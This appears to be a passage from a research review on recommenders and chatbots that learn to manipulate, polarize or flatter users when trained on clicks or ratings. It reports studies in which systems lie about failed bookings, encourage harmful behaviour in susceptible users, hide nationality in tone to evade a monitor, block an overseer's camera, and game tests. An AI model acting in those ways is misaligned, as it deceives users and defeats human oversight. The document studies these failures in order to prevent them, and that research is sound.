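Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. The learners often cooperated when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

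The replacement step compares learners after their earlier choices have affected their rewards. A learner that has cooperated for several steps earns 0, while one that has defected for several steps earns −½, so the cooperator survives. This can happen even if the replacement step uses only a single step's reward. A learner that switches to defecting earns ½ once and may be copied, but from then on it earns −½ and falls behind. Because a learner's current policy is a good predictor of its recent behavior, selecting on current reward also selects for past cooperation.

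Krueger and colleagues ran controls to separate this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon. An outer loop that adjusted each learner to maximize its total reward produced cooperation only when it counted reward over more than one step. Q-learning with a one-step horizon and no outer loop cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Its previous and current moves usually matched, so it mostly compared a reward of 0 for cooperating with −½ for defecting. A similar correlation distorted what Uesato and colleagues' decoupled Q-learning learned before they corrected for it. Krueger and colleagues had, however, started their Q-learner with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and without this kind of start it always learned to defect.

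The same reasoning applies if engineers select the recommender. A company might test several recommenders for a month and keep the one with the most clicks. Each recommender might optimize only the next click, but the company's choice would depend on how each one influenced users over the whole month.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates in one copy and then moves to another, its successor collects the benefit. Cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage over its rivals, so the replacement step stops favouring cooperation. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

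### A news service with changing readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. That type of reader then becomes more or less loyal to the service, depending on their interest in the top article, and slightly more interested in that type of article. Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives in a similar simulation.

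The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically dominated the audience.

More accurate recommenders might cause more change by showing people what they already like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those from population-based training caused more change than ordinary ones above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The result above 60% suggests that selection favoured influence.

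Context swapping didn't help here because each copy of the service developed a different audience, so a learner that moved between copies kept facing readers who needed different recommendations. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift was present "by construction", since they had programmed readers to like whatever they saw, so the experiment tests only whether a training method increases that shift.

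### Learning to polarize political readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that this setup didn't resemble the reinforcement learning that platforms had begun to use. Their own simulation gives a recommender 30 turns with one user. On each turn it recommends an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns 1 point if the user clicks. Five users differ in how likely they are to click at the start:

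| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into their simulation. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and the centrist user's chances never change. They based the rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but they simplified it heavily. The simulation therefore tests whether a standard algorithm will discover such an effect and use it, not whether recommendations polarize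 real people.

Some arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that the user is strong-left. Thirty left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing one to the 75% maximum, so the full sequence would earn 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks on average. This provocation would earn more clicks only if the recommender had at least nine turns.

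The recommender used a form of Q-learning that has no neural network and is guaranteed to converge to the best policy. Its state contained only the number of articles recommended from each source and the number clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode on left-wing and centrist articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. With right-wing users it followed the same pattern with the sides reversed. Centrist users, who could not be polarized, got recommendations that matched their original preferences, so a general tendency to recommend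 provocative articles probably does not explain the results.

The same sequence of profiling, polarizing and satisfying appeared with four users who were not in the training. Two were more extreme than the original users, and two disliked centrist articles. This transfer is not very surprising, because the recommender is not given users' identities, so a new user whose clicks resemble those of a training user produces a state like those in training. The new users also followed the same polarization rule as the original users.

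Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first ten turns and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. This is a basic bandit algorithm, which learns which option yields the most reward without accounting for how its choices change the user. Although the baseline earned similar rewards, repeated training runs of the recommender kept converging on the tampering policy.

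The baseline also polarizes users somewhat, though this is unintended. If three of its ten random articles are right-wing and the factor is 1.1, the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises from 40% to 53%. Its later rewards therefore include some benefit from this influence.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) built on this work by rewarding recommenders for moving simulated users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. This simulates deliberate misuse, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded recommenders only for clicks.

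### Learning how people's preferences change

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender found its strategy by trial and error. A company would probably not want to try thousands of strategies on its customers, but it could use its records to build a model of how they respond and try the strategies on the model. This approach is closer to planning with a learned model of people, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

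In their simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. The user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an opposite. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of content, called a slate, and the user picks an item x with probability

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) × exp(β x·u).

Here u is the user's preferences, P(s = x) is the item's share of the slate s, and β controls how reliably the user picks what they like. Users start with preferences around 130°. Carroll and colleagues made β highest for users at 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users' preferences towards that angle. The recommender can do this because users expect future slates to resemble the current one and drift towards preferences that such slates would satisfy.

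The learned model isn't given these rules of drift. It is a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, which reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The formula above then converts preferences into predicted choices:

P(next choice | history, slate) = Σ P(next choice | u, slate) × P(u | history), summed over all preferences u.

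The network never observes users' preferences, but it can learn about them from users' choices. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that users actually made as probable as possible. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a user with a certain history prefers sport and a 30% chance that they prefer politics. On a slate with one item of each, a sports fan picks sport 80% of the time and a politics fan picks it 20% of the time. The predicted chance of sport is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. If users with this history pick sport only half the time, training moves the two probabilities towards 50% each.

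To predict what a new recommender would do to a user, Carroll and colleagues simulate the future in a loop, called a rollout:

1. The network reads the history and estimates the user's next preferences.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history, and the loop starts again.

Averaging many rollouts gives a forecast of how preferences would change. The network trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On other histories of the same kind, it estimated the next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. Forecasts for a new recommender are harder, because each simulated step can lead to a history unlike any in the data.

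### Penalizing induced preference shifts

An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that the system's own choices cause. Engagement alone puts no price on such shifts. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define which shifts are harmful. They named a few "safe shifts" that they were prepared to trust and penalized a recommender for moving users away from them:

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

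At step t, the user picks item xₜ. Their preferences are uₜ under the recommender and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ under the safe shift. The penalty is large if the user enjoys what they pick only because their preferences have changed.

The experiments used two safe shifts. The first is no change at all, so every item is evaluated by the user's initial preferences. The second is the natural preference shift, also used in natural-shift reward, which is how the user's preferences would probably have developed without the system. Subtracting the penalties is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of engagement under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, and the experiments weighted all three equally. An item that scores 0.9 under the user's current, changed preferences but −0.1 under the initial ones and 0 under the natural ones totals 0.8. An item that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 totals 1.7, so the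 penalized recommender chooses it instead.

Carroll and colleagues first trained and evaluated recommenders with full access to the true rules of preference change:

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
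| long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning with a long horizon got the most engagement by driving users towards one region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, what they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the longer horizon became an advantage, because the recommender could account for how the current slate would affect later penalties.

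Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, which many companies would consider large. The summed score also favours the penalized recommenders, because they were trained to maximize it. A higher score is therefore evidence that the training worked, but it can't establish that users would be better off.

### When the model overrates a manipulative policy

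A real company would have to train and evaluate its recommender with the learned model. Carroll and colleagues tested this by comparing each recommender's true summed score with the model's estimate:

| Long-horizon recommender | Trained with | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | true rules | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| no penalty | learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| penalty | true rules | 16.05 | 14.87 |
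| penalty | learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender trained inside the model scored 15.52, slightly below the 16.05 it could reach with the true rules. The model's estimates also correctly ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but they were 2.58 and 3.81 points too high for the unpenalized ones. A company that approved any recommender with an estimated score above 7 would have approved one whose true score was 3.36.

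Most of this error comes from the natural-shift term. For the unpenalized recommender trained in the model, estimated engagement was 6.49, close to the true 6.40, but the natural-shift term was estimated at 1.48 when its true value was −1.83. To estimate this term, the model has to infer what a user wanted before the recommender influenced them, then predict how those preferences would have developed under a different system. Carroll and colleagues found that this kind of estimate was less accurate than the others, so the model was least reliable about the harm that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

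A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it picks the plan with the highest prediction. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 and the model predicts 10, while a manipulative plan is worth 6 but the model predicts 9. The planner chooses the honest one. But if it also considers a hundred other manipulative plans, with predictions scattered a few points around 9, at least one will probably have a prediction above 10, and the planner will choose a manipulative plan instead. So a more thorough search can lead to a worse choice with the same model.

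The table shows a small sign of this. The penalized recommender trained in the model scored higher in the model than the one trained with the true rules, although the one trained with the true rules was better. The difference was small, and the recommenders chose from only six kinds of slate at each step, which limited the ways they could find the model's mistakes. A planner that composed its own messages would have far more ways to find them.

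### A random feed as the natural course of events

Ideally, natural preferences would be those of a user who could see all the available content and freely decide what to become interested in. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences users would develop with a recommender that shows content at random. This recommender follows no strategy and doesn't give users a false impression of what else is available.

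A random feed still influences people. It reflects the catalogue, so if 60% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, the "natural" user spends much of their time watching it. In this simulation, the random feed also moved preferences away from their starting point, but in the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. Kanwal and Tran add that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, and a single random feed does not account for either.

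The random feed's effects may also be harder to estimate on a real platform. In half of Carroll and colleagues' training histories, the recommender showed the full range of content 80% of the time, so the network's training data included something close to a random feed. A platform that has always personalized its recommendations would have little such data.

### The assumed link between preferences and choices

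The method also depends on the formula for how users choose. Carroll and colleagues assume that they know it, because choices alone aren't enough to determine both what people want and how reliably they act on it. A reader who clicks on politics seven times out of ten might like it a little and choose consistently, or love it and choose carelessly. The assumed formula can also be wrong. If people click on an article because it makes them angry, a model that treats clicks as a sign of liking will wrongly infer that they have come to like being angry.

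Estimates stayed fairly accurate with a moderately wrong formula and got worse as the error grew. A wrong formula also tended to predict choices less well, so a company could compare several formulas on data it had set aside. But two formulas might predict the same choices and still imply different preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest avoiding the need to infer hidden preferences by measuring how a person's choices change in a fixed situation. This would miss preference changes that don't affect choices in that situation.

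### Simulated users built from language models

Newer simulations use language models as users, so researchers don't have to write a formula for every reaction. *SimUSER* (2025) describes language-model users who saw recommendations only for action and horror films. They began to rate films in those genres higher as they scrolled, especially after more than 20 pages. People show a similar exposure effect, and here it appeared without a rule like the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. The model may have learned this effect from human writing or just repeated what was in its recent context.

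Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated a much larger feedback loop, with 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, all built from real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 cycles, the shoppers chose from recommendations, and the recommender then retrained on their choices. The shoppers periodically revised written profiles of their own interests. The range of items shoppers saw narrowed less with recommenders that generate a code for the next item than with traditional ones that score each item. But Yang and colleagues measured exposure, so the results don't show whether any recommender gained by changing what shoppers wanted.

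The accuracy of these users is doubtful. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, instructed simulated film viewers to be more active, which should have affected only how long they browsed. In one simulator, their average satisfaction rose from 3.18 to 7.44. It still rose from 3.06 to 6.51 when poor recommendations outnumbered good ones by nine to one. In real film ratings, more active users give lower scores on average. A recommender trained on this simulated satisfaction could score well by making users browse more, whether or not its recommendations were good. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by having the simulator judge each page's quality before deciding whether to continue.

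Simulated users may also be too passive or too forgetful. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) mathematically models people who notice their opinions drifting and click less in response. Clicking less as the drift grows limits it better than clicking at a fixed lower rate, at least if everyone else stays passive. The users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation couldn't defend themselves this way. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses language models as members of a social network, but they don't remember earlier posts, so a slow campaign of persuasion can't build on their memory of those posts.

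Some companies and researchers already train recommenders on models of real users. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict likes, shares, dislikes and comments, using a sample from records of 636 million interactions by 2.5 million users of a short-video platform. They then froze this model and used it to train a smaller recommender. The recommender proposes several items for the same user history, and its reward for each is the frozen model's predicted rating of that item.

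This recommender gains nothing by changing a user, because each reward comes from a single step with a fixed history. The world model could support longer plans, though, since Li and colleagues define the next state as the history plus the recommended item and the user's reaction. If developers rewarded the recommender for the total predicted rating over many steps, it would have an incentive to change users whenever the model predicted that doing so would raise the total. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) already trains over sessions of up to 20 interactions, with clicks as the reward, in a simulator whose users get bored and leave if the content is too uniform. Whether such training rewards tampering depends on whether the simulated users' tastes can change.

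Real logs could in principle show how users' tastes change, but many lack the necessary data. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyses six months of data from a news app whose users state their interests when they join and can revise them later. The available data contain only each user's latest profile, not a full history of revisions, so researchers can't compare users' stated interests before and after months of recommendations. That comparison would have provided a check on preferences inferred from clicks.

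## Experiments with language models trained on feedback

A chatbot writes its own messages, so it has many more ways to earn a good reaction, including lying, than a recommender, which can influence people only through the items it selects. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. Companies have reasons to train chatbots this way because the ratings are free and satisfied users come back.

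### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation, with 28 variants and 128,000 different opening situations.

| Environment | Situation | What tends to earn a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | support for the wish | to encourage the user, even with practical tips |
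| Booking assistance | the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | not mentioning the error | to claim success, stall, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | the user trying it and enjoying it | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | the user's question reveals an opinion | agreement | to agree with even extreme views |

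Language models also simulated the users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote the users' follow-up messages and gave most of the ratings. Its ratings for action advice were not realistic enough, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini for those.

The chatbot itself started as another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single replies labelled good or bad, whereas many other methods need two replies to compare. Training repeats a simple loop:

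1. The current chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. The researchers collect the conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings.
3. KTO makes the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts again, until ratings stop rising.

Like other trial-and-error learners, the chatbot can learn a harmful reply only if it first produces something close to one. At first it rarely did, apart from some bad advice in the action environment and a lot of political flattery. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

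In the booking environment, the chatbot learned the behavior that Lang and colleagues' theory predicts when a rater can't see an error message. The results in the other environments depend more on how the researchers set up the users. Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice setup is unrealistic, because users who try the harmful action enjoy it and then rate the chatbot higher. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can overcome a model's safety training when users reward harmful replies, but not how often real users reward them.

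Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon did not prevent harm. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Long campaigns of persuasion therefore remain largely untested in this setup.

### Singling out susceptible users

Most people would not give a therapist a good rating for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who did not. The chatbot also received background on each user, with hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions.

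Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank. It also persisted when the background no longer described these users as gullible, so the chatbot could use other differences between the groups.

Treating even this small a group differently can raise the chatbot's total score. Suppose a gameable user gives encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. With 2 gameable users in 100, honesty towards everyone scores 98 − 2 = 96 points, encouraging everyone scores −96, and encouraging only the two gameable users scores the full 100. The gain over honesty is just 4 points, but the chatbot can recognize the conversations that produce it, so it can get those points without changing its replies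 to anyone else.

The same fact makes the behaviour hard to spot. A tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of finding none with a gameable user.

Paid raters are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who talk to the chatbot themselves are an exception, since they may reveal their weaknesses as they do.

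### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied users whose wishes are hidden. They used RLVER, an existing environment for training empathetic chatbots. In RLVER, a language model plays the user and reports an emotion score, which serves as the reward. In the standard mix of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

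Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with that share set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of these posters to be at fault. The researchers mainly measured how often the model told those posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs.

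Before training, it did so for 34% of them. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%, and each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. In runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the rise averaged 13 points. Among at-fault posters who had asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, the rise was still 11 points.

A chatbot that can't identify validation-seekers has to choose a reply by its average score. Suppose validation-seekers rate reassurance 8 and criticism 4, while other users rate reassurance 6 and criticism 7. If v is the share of validation-seekers, reassurance averages 6 + 2v and criticism averages 7 − 3v. Reassurance therefore scores higher once v exceeds 20%, even when most users would prefer criticism. In RLVER, predicting a user's goal from their first message gave a balanced accuracy of only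 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

The chatbot could still tell which posters were at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated this ability from the chatbot's readiness to reassure anyone, and found that only the readiness changed. The chatbot also gave innocent posters more reassurance. Teaching it to recognize fault would therefore not solve the problem.

When the researchers revealed users' goals during training, the chatbot mostly targeted particular users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. At least 96% of the time, it reassured posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, so they received almost no honest criticism. It reassured at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training, so knowing more about users protected some of them.

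The effect persisted when an outside judge replaced the emotion score. The judge rated the whole dialogue without seeing the user's goal, but it saw the user's reactions, so its ratings probably still reflected the preference for reassurance. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none was 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score.

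Empathetic chatbots released by other teams showed a similar pattern. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they came from to reassure at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, and the largest rise was from 30% to 64%. These chatbots also differ from their original models in training data and method, so the mix of users may not be the cause. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence, though they cover one family of simulated users and one kind of advice.

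### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Scores often did not change, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no differences. These general tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots also looked normal on most standard measures of sycophancy and empathy.

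Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced harm in therapy talk only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on the tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations it classified as harmful. In different versions, it followed a general instruction, applied a list of principles or scored harm from 1 to 5. Another version used the rejected conversations as bad examples for KTO. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

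In the booking environment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to make users doubt their plans, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector failed in a similar way. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed many harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

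More recent evidence also suggests that language models are unreliable judges of subtle manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected replies from customer-service assistants, some of which had secret instructions to steer the customer. General-purpose language models averaged at most 62% when judging whether a reply exploited something the customer had disclosed. Detectors trained for this task reached 79% when given only the reply, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training.

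Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried to make the learned strategy readable. They left the chatbot's weights unchanged and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the chatbot's instructions to raise the reward. In one environment, modelled on Williams and colleagues' work, the chatbot earned more reward for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if that user trusted AI uncritically.

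Instructions that led to frequent exploitation often described the strategy openly. Deleting those passages reduced the behaviour and improved the score the designers cared about. A model did the deleting with the target behaviour already identified, which is easier than finding an unknown exploit. The method also doesn't remove the strategy from a chatbot that has already learned it in its weights.

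### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some manipulation takes several steps, with an early action that makes a later evaluation easier to exploit. The method in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the reward for such plans without requiring anyone to recognize them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow. MONA trains each action only on

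r_MONA(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the first of three environments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The tests earn reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point on easy tests and 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training credits writing the tests with 2 points if they are easy and 1.7 if they are thorough, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits both with 1 point, so it favours neither.

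The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward and better code.

In the second environment, the model reviews loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for instance by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model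 can without that information.

The third environment is the gridworld with the camera, where pushing a block into a hole earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the intended route takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.9. The agent could instead block the camera with one block, push in the other and then push in the first. This might take 30 steps, but would earn 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Only agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

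MONA's drawback is that the agent learns a far-sighted strategy only if the overseer can see its value in advance. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 in Go, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. *MONA* therefore proposed the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

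MONA does not address manipulation within a single step, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example. It would not have helped in therapy talk, where the chatbot gives one reply and receives one rating. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a bad action sound promising.

The source of the approval matters too. In the loan environment, the researchers tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the score of its decision as the approval. The hidden signals returned because the frozen copy responded to the tone of the summary. Approval prevented the exploit only when it was based on what seemed useful beforehand, not on the outcome.

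### Ratings given after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that raters are easy to mislead because they have to predict how useful advice will be, and the advice itself shapes their prediction. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

Suppose s is a possible state of the world and U(s) is its value to the user. A rater who judges immediately estimates

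V_foresight = Σₛ b(s | conversation) × U(s),

where b is what the rater believes after the conversation. Hindsight replaces that belief with the probabilities P of a simulator that has not seen the conversation:

V_hindsight = Σₛ P(s) × U(s).

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and is considering one that lacks it. A set with 8K is worth 0.8 to them, and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that this set has 8K, the customer's estimate of its value rises to 0.8, but a simulator with accurate information about the product still rates it −1. Even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, the chatbot can't influence its mistakes, so it gains nothing by trying.

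Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on what to buy, where to eat and which courses to take. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers, their ratings and the outcomes of their decisions. Training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the real value of their decisions, while training on hindsight ratings, given after customers saw the simulated outcomes, raised both.

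They then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, participants rated the chatbot again on the same scale. A purchase that met the requirement was worth up to 1, no purchase was worth 0, and an unsuitable purchase was worth −1.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
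|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The study also shows that deception learned from simulated raters can mislead real people, at least about facts they can't check.

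Feedback given in hindsight counters false expectations that the outcome exposes, but it may miss advice that stops people from acting. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have learned that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking chatbot's remarks about the weather could go unnoticed in the same way.

The simulated future also has to be long enough. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice environment, a user who took up smoking had a good first experience and rated the chatbot more highly, so feedback given with hindsight over the same short period would have rewarded the bad advice. If advice changes a person's values, as conspiracy content changed Bob's, the person may still approve of the advice years later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, long-term consequences will need better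 simulations.

*MONA* objects to hindsight feedback for another reason. Rating actions by their outcomes lets an agent discover multi-step exploits that no overseer understands, and a sequence of actions can rig those outcomes. The MONA method relies instead on raters' foresight, which a single persuasive reply can distort. *MONA* suggests keeping foresight and countering single-step manipulation with other methods, such as better oversight.

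### Feedback loops without further training

A deployed language model can adapt to feedback without any change to its weights. Suppose the rated assistant keeps a record of its actions and ratings: help 6, help 6, flattery 5, help 8, help 8. A model that reads this record before meeting its next user could infer that early flattery raises later ratings, and so flatter that user early.

Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when models exploit vague or faulty feedback as they repeatedly revise their work. *COBALT* (2026), which credits the idea to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues, among others, found that even the latest models it tested often changed their programs in coding tasks to satisfy incorrect test results.

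*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used one language model as both the writer of essays and the evaluator that scored them. The writer revised each essay in response to the evaluator's comments. The evaluator's scores could diverge from those of human readers, even though both applied the same criteria. This experiment measured how well the score tracked quality, whereas Pan and colleagues had focused on harmful side effects.

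The problem can be common when the feedback is an easily computed measure of success. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues let coding agents optimize programs over many rounds. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the measured score without improving performance on the real task. On another, 46.8% did.

The evaluators in these loops were programs or language models, so the results apply to human overseers only by analogy. They still show a gap in the remedies, because MONA, hindsight ratings and decoupled approval change what training rewards but do not directly limit what a trained model infers from the reactions it sees. To close that gap, developers would also have to control which reactions the model can read and remember.

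### How far simulated raters resemble people

Simulated users let researchers study behaviour that would be unethical to practise on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used them alongside human participants for this reason and because they can produce far more conversations. Simulated users are also starting to be used in ordinary training. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes systems that include one in the reinforcement-learning loop, where its quirks can affect what the agent learns.

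*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users cooperated too readily and rarely objected to mistakes. They also rated the service too highly; GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the scale.

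Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English.

Differences between individuals are even harder to reproduce. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chatbots, and GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order overall as the real ones, but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own earlier answers did. They also discussed different topics from the real participants and were much more alike.

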